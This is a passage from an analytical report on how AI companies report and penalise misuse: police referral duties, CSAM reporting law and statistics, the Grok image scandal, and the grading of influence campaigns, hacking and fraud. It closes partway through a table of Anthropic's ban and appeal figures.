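The words "any person" include the user, so this statute doesn't stop OpenAI from telling the police about a suicidal adult. OpenAI's own policy is not to. The words "without delay" make it harder for a company to justify waiting. Someone could fairly ask Anthropic why an emergency that justified disclosure on Tuesday didn't justify it the previous Saturday, although the answer may be that nobody had read the messages by Saturday.

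The European Union goes further. Under Article 18 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), a hosting service must promptly inform the authorities if it becomes aware of information raising a suspicion that a crime threatening someone's life or safety has happened, is happening or is likely to happen. If the company can't tell which member state is concerned, it can inform the authorities where it is based, or Europol, the EU's police agency.

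Article 18's threshold looks lower than OpenAI's. Suppose a user in Lyon writes for days about shooting his former colleagues but never mentions a date. OpenAI's reviewers might decide that the risk isn't imminent, but Article 18 requires only a suspicion that the crime is likely, so the company might still have to report him. OpenAI's April post gives one test and doesn't mention a lower one for Europe. Suicide is generally not a crime in the EU, so Article 18 wouldn't normally cover a user who threatens only himself.

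It is less certain whether Article 18 applies to a private chat. The EU wrote the DSA mainly for services that store what their users post, such as social networks and web hosts. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish DSA reports, which suggests they accept that the law covers at least part of what they do.

On 10 June 2026, four months after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, the Canadian government tabled Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act. It is the first Canadian bill to impose direct safety duties on chatbots, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Online Harms AI Audit*. The bill still has to go through Parliament and doesn't bind anyone yet. The centre's summary doesn't mention a duty to report users to the police, which British Columbia's premier had asked for. The audit mainly examined what chatbots will produce under pressure. Roughly one in three attempts got four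 popular chatbots to produce harmful content or help with it. A company could fix that by improving its chatbot's refusals, without reporting users to the police.

The effect of a duty to report would depend heavily on its threshold. If a company had 900 million users and one in a million were planning serious violence, there would be 900 such people. If the company's checks caught 90 per cent of them and wrongly flagged one in 100,000 of the other users, the police would receive 810 reports about dangerous people and about 9,000 about harmless ones, so roughly one report in twelve would be correct. These numbers are invented, but the imbalance is hard to avoid when so few users are dangerous.

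A law that punished companies for missed threats but not for mistaken reports would encourage them to lower their thresholds and report more harmless people. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by requiring a human to read the conversation before a company reports it, and by limiting the duty to report to threats that the reviewer finds credible. This narrower duty would still have covered the Tumbler Ridge account if, as the families allege, OpenAI's investigators found the threat credible.

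## Why is sexual abuse material handled differently?

CSAM is handled differently mainly because US law requires companies to report it, whereas they can usually decide for themselves about threats of violence.

### The duty to report

Section 2258A of title 18 of the US Code sets out the duty to report. Under the *CyberTipline Modernization Act of 2018*, a company must report an apparent offence "as soon as reasonably possible after obtaining actual knowledge" of it. The report goes to the CyberTipline, run by NCMEC, which makes it available to the police. In 2024 Congress extended the duty to the online enticement of children and child sex trafficking, and raised the fines, according to NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a wake up call*.

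US law doesn't require companies to monitor, scan or search users' activity for sexual abuse material, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §2258A*. A company breaks the law only if it knows about such material and doesn't report it. For a service with at least 100 million monthly users, the fine can reach $850,000 for a first offence and $1 million for a repeat. Congress has a constitutional reason not to order searches, because defendants could then argue that the company was acting for the government and needed a warrant.

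Because of this gap, a company that never looks for abuse material will rarely have any to report. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, more than 2,000 companies have registered to report, but just over 300 submitted reports in 2025. Some of the others may have had nothing to report, and some may not have checked.

### A rule about content

For violence, OpenAI's reviewers have to predict whether a user will hurt someone soon. Under section 2258A, they mostly don't have to make that prediction about child sexual abuse material. OpenAI says it has seen users upload such material and ask ChatGPT to describe it in detail. Suppose a man does this with a twenty-year-old photograph. The victim is now an adult, and the man may never go near a child. OpenAI's test for violence would probably not lead to a report, because no one is in imminent danger, but section 2258A still requires the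 company to report him.

The statute treats imminence in the opposite way to OpenAI's test. A company must report an apparent offence that has happened, but may choose whether to report signs that someone is planning or about to commit one.

NCMEC does much of the work of deciding which cases are urgent. In 2025 it received 21.3 million reports and escalated more than 53,000 of them, about one in 400, to the police as urgent or as involving a child in imminent danger. Companies can mark a report as urgent, but they don't have to be sure that a child is in danger before sending a report.

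Companies still have to judge what an image shows. A father might upload a picture of his toddler's rash to ask whether she needs a doctor, and a classifier could easily flag it. A human reviewer should recognize that the picture isn't abuse material. OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026), a set of proposals for lawmakers and other companies, recommends human review before anyone sends a report.

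OpenAI bans people who try to get ChatGPT to write sexual stories about children because this violates its policy, even if no illegal material is involved. It says it reports those accounts to NCMEC when apparent CSAM is involved.

The law also makes safeguards against CSAM harder to test. A company can ask its model how to make a bomb to see whether it answers, but producing CSAM is a crime even if the aim is to find a weakness. OpenAI wants legal protection for companies that run such tests in good faith. OpenAI would itself benefit from that protection, but a company that can't test a safeguard may first learn of a failure from its users.

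### What the counts measure

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish how much they send to NCMEC, though not always in the same units.

| Company | Period | CyberTipline reports | Pieces of content |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | January–June 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 |
| OpenAI | January–June 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 |
| Anthropic | July–December 2025 | Not given | 5,005 |

The latest total in OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* is about 69 per cent higher than the total for the same months of 2025. This doesn't prove that abuse grew at the same rate, because more people may have used OpenAI's products or the company may have got better at finding the material.

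These figures don't count offenders either. OpenAI says that it may submit several reports about one user or image, and that it sends supplementary reports in the worst cases, such as ongoing abuse. In its proposals, it recommends that companies bundle reports by user or incident instead of filing one per file. Its own totals come to almost exactly one piece of content per report, which suggests that it doesn't bundle much yet. If it started to, its number of reports could fall sharply even if users behaved the same way.

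The table doesn't show that Claude is safer than ChatGPT. ChatGPT has so many users that it would probably produce more reports even if those users were no worse than anyone else's. It also makes images, which gives people another kind of misuse to attempt. Anthropic says its detection targets material that users upload to its own services, so its count won't cover everything that happens when another firm builds on Claude.

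How hard a company looks matters at least as much. Suppose one company has 100 million users who upload 10,000 illegal images, and it catches 90 per cent of them. Another has 10 million users who upload 5,000, and it catches 10 per cent. The first reports 9,000 images and the second reports 500. The second company has five times as many illegal images per user, but ranking the two by reports would make it look safer.

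### Reports that help nobody

NCMEC received 67,000 reports linked to generative AI in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025, according to its *Generative AI (GAI)*. The 2025 total is the best-known figure on AI and child abuse, but it has been misunderstood. Amazon sent 1.1 million of those reports after scanning images and videos from the public web that it was considering as training data for its models, and the reports contained nothing the police could act on.

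When people at Amazon reviewed the 1,098,047 reports, they found that 99.6 per cent were false positives. Only 4,376 were CSAM, and the company retracted the rest. Amazon had deliberately used a broad threshold to avoid missing anything. Such a threshold is terrible for reporting crimes, though it is sensible for filtering a training set, where discarding a harmless picture matters very little.

Riana Pfefferkorn, a legal researcher at Stanford, blames the reporting form as well. In her January 2026 *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, she complained that the form had a single checkbox for "Generative AI". A company might tick it for an AI-made image, an old photograph in training data, or a written request that the model refused. Journalists and politicians had spent six months treating the boxes Amazon ticked as evidence of large numbers of AI-made abuse images. NCMEC replied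 that it was working on a more detailed form, but that a report's usefulness depends on the information a company chooses to include.

NCMEC has since broken down the rest of the 2025 total:

- more than 145,000 reports of people using AI to engage with or alter a CSAM file, without any text prompt in the report;
- more than 30,000 of people uploading a file and using text prompts to try to generate CSAM;
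- more than 7,000 of people generating or possessing AI-made CSAM;
- more than 12,000 of CSAM that companies found in training data;
- more than 3,000 of other uses, such as exploitation through chat;
- more than 133,000 that didn't make clear how anyone had used AI.

The first three groups total about 182,000, roughly an eighth of the 1.5 million. That is still a lot of people trying to do something vile, and the smaller figure is probably the better one to quote.

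Thin reports are a problem beyond AI too. Over 10 per cent of all the reports that companies sent in 2025 lacked enough information for NCMEC to locate the offence, so it couldn't pass them to a local police force. NCMEC named twelve companies that left out this information in more than half their reports. They included Amazon's AI division, Character.AI's parent company and xAI, though NCMEC adds that Amazon and xAI improved considerably in early 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic weren't on the list. Senator Charles Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to companies that he was "alarmed" by the findings, according to The Washington Times (2026).

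The statute doesn't help much here, because it punishes companies for failing to report but lets them decide most of what a report contains. A company worried about fines can protect itself by reporting everything, which NCMEC then has to sort.

### OpenAI's warnings

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI released a new image classifier, free to organisations it has vetted. Unlike hash-matching, it can assess unfamiliar images, and it indicates whether AI may have made them. In OpenAI's own evaluation, it found about as many abusive images as the company's existing tool while flagging 48 per cent fewer images overall.

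Reviewers would still have many flags to check. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that at invideo AI, which makes video software, one flagged case in four led to a ban. At fal, which hosts image and video models, reviewers confirmed 72 per cent of the high-confidence flags as new CSAM. A company that banned and reported people on the classifier's score alone would make many false accusations.

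On the same day, OpenAI announced a new response to people who ask ChatGPT for such material. ChatGPT already refused these requests, but now a warning also interrupts the user, explains the consequences and points them towards specialist help. OpenAI removes the conversation and suspends access to ChatGPT for 24 hours, though the user can still reach that help. Repeated violations can lead to longer suspensions, then a permanent ban or a report to the authorities.

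Under its September 2025 rule, OpenAI banned users immediately and reported every instance of CSAM to NCMEC, "including uploads and requests". In April 2026 it asked US states to make sure that people who try to solicit or produce CSAM with a prompt can be prosecuted, even if the model refuses. Seven months later, a person who asks for CSAM may get a warning and a day's suspension, which looks odd next to the 2025 rule.

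The change makes more sense if OpenAI distinguishes searching for material from uploading or trying to make it. Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026) says the warnings respond to prompts "seeking material that sexualizes children", and Newsroom America refers to attempts to find it.

A man might ask ChatGPT where he can find sexual pictures of young girls. He has shown an alarming interest, but OpenAI has no illegal image and doesn't know whether he has ever had one. If it bans him, he can ask another chatbot, and nobody will have told him where to get help. A warning might reach him before he has hurt anyone. OpenAI designed its warning messages with groups that include the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a British charity that works to prevent child sexual abuse.

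If a company finds that a user has uploaded an image of child sexual abuse, it can't just issue a warning, because US law (18 U.S.C. § 2258A) requires it to report the image to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. The file may also help police identify the victim.

An attempt to make an image is harder to classify. Suppose a man uploads an ordinary photograph of his neighbour's daughter and asks ChatGPT to undress her. ChatGPT refuses, so no illegal image exists, and it's unclear whether a refused request triggers the duty to report. But he has chosen a real child who lives next door to him. He seems far more dangerous than someone who typed a search, and a day's suspension would be a very weak response. Under its 2025 rule, OpenAI would have banned and reported him, and it should state plainly that it still would.

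"Zero tolerance" can mean that a company blocks every request for sexual abuse material, or that it gives everyone who makes such a request the maximum penalty. Under the new warnings, a company still blocks every request but no longer gives the maximum penalty for some first offences. That seems reasonable, since a search alone is weak evidence of what someone has done.

A milder first response also limits the damage from mistakes. A woman whose uncle abused her as a child might ask whether pictures of her could still be online. If a classifier wrongly flagged her question, a warning would be hurtful, but a ban and a report to NCMEC would be much worse. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have jointly commissioned guidance on how AI systems should respond when someone discloses abuse.

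### Grok and the choice between bans and product changes

In the Grok scandal of early 2026, the chatbot itself made the images. Users of the social network X, which xAI then owned, could ask for them by replying to someone's photograph, and Grok often posted the result publicly.

xAI's acceptable use policy already banned pornographic depictions of real people and the sexualisation of children. In early January X warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, including permanent suspension.

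The threat had several weaknesses. It covered illegal content, but in many places it isn't clearly illegal to make a picture of an adult woman in a bikini without her consent, and Section 2258A doesn't cover adults. Enforcement would also have been slow. Davidson and colleagues' figure of at least 20,000 images is more than 1,000 a day, so reviewing each for two minutes would have taken about 35 hours daily. Since most of xAI's reports to NCMEC in 2025 didn't show where the offence had happened, users had little reason to expect police involvement.

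xAI then changed the product. On 9 January it limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, which made users easier to identify but left the capability on sale. On 14 January X announced that it had blocked the Grok account from editing photographs of real people into revealing clothing, for subscribers as well.

Regulators mostly acted against the company and its product. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on 12 January, and California's attorney general demanded that xAI stop producing the images. On 26 January the European Commission opened an investigation under the DSA into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks before it added Grok's features.

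For this kind of misuse, removing the capability is clearly better than relying on bans. A ban comes after the picture is public, so it does little for the woman in it. Removing the capability also works without anyone having to judge the user's intent. It does prevent some legitimate uses, such as a swimwear shop dressing a model who has agreed to it, but that is a small loss compared with thousands of women being shown undressed in public images.

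A company can't always make that choice. If ChatGPT stopped accepting photographs, people couldn't show it a rash or a broken boiler to get help. Blocking image generation also doesn't address users who already have abusive images, so the company still needs to ban those users and report them to NCMEC.

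## How do companies grade hacking, fraud and influence campaigns?

OpenAI grades influence campaigns by how far they spread, and Anthropic gives hackers a risk score from 0 to 100. Neither company seems to have published a scale for fraud. The grades don't appear to decide the penalty. OpenAI has banned both people whose propaganda almost nobody saw and people whose hoax drew a response from a member of the European Parliament.

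### What threat-intelligence reports contain

Most of what the public knows about organised misuse comes from threat-intelligence reports, in which a company describes operations it found and stopped. OpenAI's case studies usually explain who seems to have been behind the accounts, what those people asked ChatGPT to do, and how much effect the campaign had. OpenAI says in its May 2024 report, *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations*, that it publishes its findings to promote information sharing and good practice.

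Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers hacking, influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). The cases date from December 2025 to August 2026. According to CyberScoop, one case involved a group of Chinese undergraduates who produced hacking tools.

Anthropic writes that the cases in its report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. That is a sensible way to choose cases for other security teams, who would learn little from another crude phishing email, but it means readers can't use the report to work out how common each kind of misuse is. A company that bans a thousand romance scammers for every spy might still publish a report on three spies and one romance scammer.

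Google and Microsoft also run large security businesses, so they can compare how people use their AI models to attacks they see elsewhere. In January 2025 Google's analysts reported that state-backed hackers were using its Gemini model to work faster but had not yet gained new abilities from it. In July 2026 Microsoft described a way of stealing data from guests through a hotel's WiFi. Anthropic says a Russian espionage group that misused Claude used the same method. Microsoft's report supports that part of Anthropic's account, but not the part about what Claude did.

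### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI rates influence campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo published in 2020 through Brookings, an American think tank. Nimmo was then director of investigations at Graphika, a company that studies online networks, according to Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale*. He later joined OpenAI.

Researchers who expose a campaign rarely know what its operators wanted to achieve, and it's hard to measure whether a false story changed anyone's mind. As Nimmo explains in *The Breakout Scale*, his system relies on things that researchers can observe as soon as the material appears. It has six categories:

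1. The campaign stays in one community on one platform.
2. It reaches one community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform.
3. It reaches several communities on several platforms.
4. Mainstream media amplify it.
5. High-profile people, such as celebrities or political candidates, amplify it.
6. It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence.

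Suppose fake accounts post a story in one Facebook group claiming that a city has poisoned its tap water. This campaign is in Category 1. If the accounts also post the story to like-minded people on Telegram, the campaign moves to Category 2. It reaches Category 3 when parents' groups and gardening groups on both platforms start to share the story. A newspaper report would move it to Category 4, and a famous singer repeating the story would move it to Category 5. If the city then shut off the water, the campaign would reach Category 6.

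Operators can do much of the early spreading themselves by opening more accounts on more platforms. To get beyond Category 3, they need help from a journalist or public figure, who may not know where the story came from. Nimmo stresses that such people need to know that influence operators may target them.

Unlike the other rules, the rule about violence depends on what a message contains. Read literally, it assigns Category 6 to a campaign that urges people to burn down a waterworks, even if only forty people see it.

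### Two Russian campaigns

OpenAI exposed the Russian campaign around the fake institute in Israel in August 2026 and put the campaign at the low end of Category 3. The institute's website listed thinkers such as Noam Chomsky and Francis Fukuyama among its experts. OpenAI checked 36 of the institute's articles and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet. The operators posted on at least five platforms, where typical posts got few views, though their Telegram channels had about 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

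OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes a Russian campaign that was the first the company had put in Category 5. The operators ran a research centre in Latin America through an invented woman called Mia Clark. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the centre claimed to specialise in the Indian diaspora in the region. It recruited local people who apparently did honest research without knowing that they worked for Russians.

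NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) links the campaign's widest reach to a hoax about schools in Peru, so the research centre doesn't seem to be the reason for the high rating. The operators said they had impersonated a regional education authority and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Some Ukrainians admire Bandera for leading a fight for independence, but many Poles revile him because his movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one of these events took place. After a Polish news report about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's supporters from entering Poland.

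*OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (Johnson, 2026) also cites fact-checks and official denials as signs of the campaign's reach. In May, for instance, the Bolivian government had to deny a story, based on a fake recording, that it was about to cut off the water to La Paz. It's debatable whether a denial counts as a "policy response", which would put the campaign in Category 6. A Polish entry ban would have been a much clearer case.

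The same October report covers an Iranian campaign that placed almost 100 articles under seven invented bylines. OpenAI put the articles in Category 4 and the campaign's social media comments in Category 2, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

| Campaign | Category | Main use of ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Fake institute in Israel | Low end of 3 | Promotional posts |
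| Russian campaign in Latin America | 5 | Internal reports |
| Iranian articles | 4 | Polishing articles and pitching them to editors |
| Iranian comments | 2 | Writing the comments |

The scale doesn't measure how much the model contributed to a campaign. The Category 5 operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior about their work. They had it write some fake leaked documents and scripts for recordings, but OpenAI says that in most cases it didn't see them create campaign material. The Iranian comments depended much more directly on ChatGPT, and hardly anyone responded to them.

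The scale doesn't measure intent either. The Polish politician's reaction didn't make the operators in Latin America any more dishonest, and their same plan might have got a lower rating if the Polish outlet had ignored the school event. The ratings measure reach, though a scale from 1 to 6 is easy to mistake for a measure of severity, and a line in Johnson's article describes it that way.

Choosing between categories also takes judgement. Category 4 requires mainstream media, and OpenAI described the outlets that carried the Iranian articles as small to medium. One of the fake authors posted in the community section of Daily Kos, an American political site, where anyone can sign up and post without prior review by staff. That is closer to posting on social media than to convincing an editor. But Antoniuk reports that one outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, and NPR cites a count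 of at least 21 articles in the Middle East Monitor, a British publication.

### Campaigns that don't need an audience

*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the Breakout Scale suits campaigns designed to go viral but has limits for those that don't need wide exposure. For example, a forged letter to one official could matter more than a video with a million views, but researchers would have nothing to measure unless the official acted on it publicly.

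OpenAI rated only part of an operation it calls "Vague Focus". It put the public part at the low end of Category 2, but wrote that it didn't have enough evidence to assess the covert part, which included attempts to manipulate people directly. Leaving the covert part unrated was right, because a low rating would have looked like a finding that it had done no harm.

Some campaigns also try to silence people. Digital Watch's *AI misuse exposed as OpenAI details global disinformation and scam networks*, a summary of OpenAI's February 2026 report, mentions efforts to mass-report dissidents. Such a campaign can work even if its messages never spread, for example if two hundred fake users complain about a dissident and he loses his account.

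In the same report, OpenAI describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT refused, but that it edited status reports on other covert operations for the same user. Digital Watch reports that related efforts continued with other tools. The user's intent was clear and the model added nothing to the plan, but a rating based on reach would depend entirely on what later happened on other companies' platforms.

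Although reach is a useful measure for the public, it is therefore a poor basis for setting penalties. A company that waited for a campaign to reach Category 4 before banning anyone would act only after newspapers had printed the campaign's false claims.

### Anthropic's risk score for hackers

Anthropic's August 2025 report included a criminal who used Claude in a data extortion scheme against at least 17 organisations and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. In November 2025 Anthropic described an espionage campaign, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, in which Claude carried out much of the hacking itself. Both reports described the harm in words. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, June 2026) added a numerical measure, the AI Risk Enablement Score.

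The score combines the user's threat profile, the model's contribution to the requested harm, and the actual or potential impact. It runs from 0 to 100 and sorts users into low, medium, high and critical tiers. It is one of the few severity scales these companies have published. Anthropic presents it as a way to decide which cases deserve attention. It doesn't tie the tiers to penalties, and everyone in the study had already lost their account.

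Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply their parts, so a zero in any part makes the total zero. Anthropic adds the parts instead. The example below uses invented numbers and weights to show how that changes the result when each part runs from 0 to 1 and counts equally.

| User | Threat profile | Model's contribution | Impact | Multiplied, out of 100 | Averaged, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
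| Criminal with working malware but no known victim | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 57 |
| Beginner who makes a dangerous program by accident | 0 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0 | 50 |
| Extortionist who has Claude tidy up a ransom note | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 8 | 63 |

There are two good reasons to add the scores instead of multiplying them. Multiplying would give a criminal a low total until he hurt someone, which is much too late. It would also give a beginner a low total, but Anthropic wants to know about him because its model has just given him something dangerous.

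But the beginner, who meant no harm, now scores nearly as high as the criminal, so basing a ban on the total would be unfair. The extortionist scores highest even though Claude only corrected his spelling, and the total doesn't show how little the model helped him.

Guru and colleagues scored 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned between March 2025 and March 2026. The average score was 46.8. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from about 33 per cent in the first half of that period to 56 per cent in the second, though the researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. They scored only accounts for which they had enough detail, so the figures don't cover everyone Anthropic banned for hacking.

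The espionage group scored 100. It had used 30 of the hacking techniques in a standard catalogue, while the median user in the study had used 16 and several low-risk users had used more than 30. The number of techniques an account used correlated only weakly with its score (0.27, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Technical skill had a similarly weak correlation, 0.28, with the other parts of the score. Anthropic concludes that the group stood out because it had Claude link many stages of an attack and make decisions along the way.

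People who used Claude to move through a network they had already broken into scored about ten points higher than the rest. That makes sense, since they were attacking a real victim and not just preparing. However, the gap may partly reflect Anthropic's scoring method, which gives such activities a high weight.

### What the attacker achieved and what the model added

Anthropic uses the word "uplift" for how much more harm someone caused with AI than they would have caused without it. The company looks for uplift in the speed, scale and depth of an operation. Uplift is the right thing to assess, but it has to be estimated because nobody can observe how the same attack would have gone without Claude.

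The Russian espionage group, which Anthropic links to the hackers known as Midnight Blizzard, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It also stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a technology authority in North Africa. Anthropic found that the group had automated much of its work, including rebuilding its tools whenever security software detected them. The company can see that in its own records, so the claim about speed is fairly strong. The claim about scale is weaker, because Russian spies were breaking into foreign ministries long before chatbots were available.

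The evidence is better in a case involving suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment. They broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Anthropic says AI agents did nearly all the work. A few skilled people might have carried out the same theft more slowly, but these criminals may not have had the skill or the time.

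Attackers also exaggerate. Some of the ShinyHunters affiliates claimed they could control the electric car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers. Anthropic rightly reports this only as a claim. OpenAI is similarly careful about the operators in Latin America, who took credit in their internal reports for events they had nothing to do with.

OpenAI's August report lists what the operators did with AI separately from what they did without it. They used ChatGPT to write posts and draw logos, while the articles on the website came from elsewhere. The Category 3 rating still covers the whole campaign. Anthropic's score has a separate part for the model's contribution, but the total combines it with the other parts.

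Both companies could publish two grades for each case, one for what the attacker achieved and one for what the model added. The second would often be a rough guess, but readers would understand the Latin American campaign much better from a high grade for reach and a low one for ChatGPT's contribution than from a 5 alone.

### Fraud

A scale based on spread wouldn't work for fraud, because a scam can succeed by fooling one person. An AI company usually sees the scammer's messages but not the bank transfers, so it often can't use the obvious measures, which are the number of victims and the amount they lost.

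OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a romance scam in Cambodia that targeted young men in Indonesia through a fake dating agency. The scammers used ChatGPT to write messages that might be more engaging and sound less obviously foreign. They wrote some prompts by hand and used automated chatbots to keep conversations going. OpenAI removed the accounts. If a scammer asks for a tender reply to a man who has just mentioned his savings, OpenAI can tell what the scammer is trying to do, but it may never learn whether the man paid.

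Anthropic's 2025 cases included a shop for stolen payment cards, a chatbot for romance scams and a service that created false identities. Its 2026 report covers a network of fake dating apps and a French-speaking hacker whose card shop had a web address imitating the French national police's. Even if Anthropic can count the stolen records, that count doesn't measure the harm. One cardholder might lose nothing because the bank cancels the card, while another loses everything in the account.

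A company could still grade fraud by what it can see, such as how many people the scammer was talking to and how much money he asked for. This would measure attempted harm, which is arguably a better basis for a penalty than actual harm, since a scammer doesn't deserve a lighter penalty just because the victim's bank stopped the payment.

### Bans, warnings and lawsuits

Companies usually start by banning a whole group of accounts, though this may only slow the operators down. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian operation that the company banned in 2024 and found back on ChatGPT in 2025. The operators were also using other companies' AI tools to make videos. OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia, but several of the groups it has caught got around this by hiding their location.

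A company can also ban the wrong person. The ShinyHunters affiliates stole AI access keys from their victims, and one affiliate used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Those requests would have appeared to the AI company to come from the key's owner. In such a case the company needs to cancel the key, but banning the owner would punish a victim.

Companies also share technical indicators, which are traces of an attack such as web addresses and digital fingerprints of harmful files. Sharing them helps people whom a ban can't protect. For example, a hospital that never uses Claude can search its own network for them. Anthropic published indicators for the Russian espionage group. But indicators become less useful as attackers change their tools, and this group had automated those changes.

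OpenAI shared information on both of its October cases with the authorities. Anthropic says it shares intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". Outsiders can't tell from this which cases the companies don't share. OpenAI's published test for reporting a user to the police is about people who threaten violence, and wouldn't naturally cover a fake think tank.

Victims may need warning more urgently than anyone else. Anthropic said in November 2025 that it had notified organisations affected by the espionage campaign as appropriate. Its September 2026 report summarises its responses as stopping the activity, improving safeguards and sharing intelligence, without mentioning warnings to victims. Anthropic may still have warned some, and a government or security company may sometimes be better placed to warn them. Anthropic presumably can't contact the 300,000 people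 whose identity records the Russian group stole, but it could tell the authority that held the records.

Lawsuits are much rarer. Microsoft sued a group it calls Storm-2139 in December 2024. According to Microsoft, the group used customers' exposed login details to get into its AI services, disabled safeguards and sold access to other people, who made sexual images of celebrities without their consent. A court order let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

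The lawsuit let Microsoft act outside its own service, which a ban can't do. It was well suited to use against a group that ran a business with a website and needed customers. It would be far less useful against state spies, who are unlikely to appear in an American court and may have nothing in the United States to seize.

### Can outsiders check the reports?

Outsiders can check some of what a campaign did in public. OpenAI first put Stop News in Category 3, largely because the campaign seemed to have arranged "information partnerships" with British websites. VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign interference online, and other researchers then showed that the partnerships were probably fictional. The operators had apparently used flaws in the websites to add material without the owners' knowledge. OpenAI lowered the campaign's rating to Category 2.

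This correction counts in favour of both OpenAI and the Breakout Scale, because researchers could test the rating without seeing any chats. It also shows that operators can make a campaign look more successful than it is by faking the signs researchers look for.

The fake institute in Israel was checked in a similar way. In *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*, Brandt writes that the institute's website listed at least three current and former experts from her own organisation, the Council on Foreign Relations, and that none of them had heard of the institute. That is good evidence that the institute was a sham, though it doesn't prove who ran it.

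Sometimes outsiders investigate misuse without relying on the AI company's report. Trend Micro, a security company, examined someone who had Google's Gemini play a patriotic American veteran to produce political posts. He also used it to help with hacking and stealing login details. Such cases are valuable because the AI company didn't choose them.

Users' prompts are much harder to verify because outsiders rarely see the chat logs. They have to trust the company's account of what the model did and what it refused to do. The company can't see everything either. The Record reports that OpenAI found ChatGPT users producing posts for Rybar, a pro-Kremlin outlet, but couldn't independently confirm how the material got online.

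Attribution is often uncertain too. OpenAI says the accounts promoting the institute very likely originated in Russia, but it couldn't determine how the operators were connected to a few real people in Israel who seem to have represented the institute. In the Latin American case, it noted the operators' unusual interest in Politology, a successor to the Russian mercenary force Wagner, but didn't attribute the campaign to a particular agency. It thought the Iranian campaign looked like the work of a company for hire but couldn't identify the company. Attribution is sometimes easier with criminals. In *Cyber Operation* (2025), OpenAI linked accounts to Russian-speaking criminal groups because the users had posted evidence of their work in a Telegram channel for such groups.

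A company may also have a stake in the case it is grading. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) covers a China-linked campaign that falsely claimed someone had compromised ChatGPT users' data. OpenAI put the campaign in Category 1 but wrote that it should still raise concerns, because it targeted a private company in a strategically important industry. That may be right, but OpenAI was the target, so the same judgment from an outside party would be more convincing.

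The choice of cases limits what the ratings can show. According to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024), none of the first five campaigns OpenAI reported scored above 2. In GZERO Media's *Generative influence*, Josh Goldstein, a researcher at Georgetown University, warned against reading too much into OpenAI's report. OpenAI had exposed 30 campaigns by October 2026, but the most skilful operators may be the hardest to catch.

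Companies can reasonably withhold some details. Anthropic anonymised the data behind its risk scores so that readers couldn't identify the users. Microsoft did not publish the names of two suspects in the United States, to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. Companies also need to keep their detection methods partly secret, for the same reason as their ban thresholds.

These reasons apply more strongly to some details than to others. OpenAI didn't name the publications that carried the Iranian articles, perhaps because the operators had deceived the publications too. Journalists identified some of them anyway, and the Middle East Monitor has since taken down the fake authors' pages. A list of the bylines and articles would have let every affected editor do the same without revealing anyone's chats or how OpenAI found the accounts.

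## What do the published enforcement figures show?

Anthropic's figures show that it banned far more accounts in early 2026 than in any earlier half-year on record, and reversed a larger share of the bans people appealed. They don't show how many bans were mistakes or how much harm the banned users had done. OpenAI publishes no worldwide total of bans, so outsiders can't compare how often the two companies ban accounts.

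### Anthropic's bans and appeals

For each half-year, Anthropic publishes how many accounts it banned, how many appeals it received, and how many appeals succeeded, which it calls overturns. It reported 1.1 million bans for the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and 11.4 million for the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The percentages below are calculated from the company's rounded counts.

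| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturns | Bans appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Bans reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
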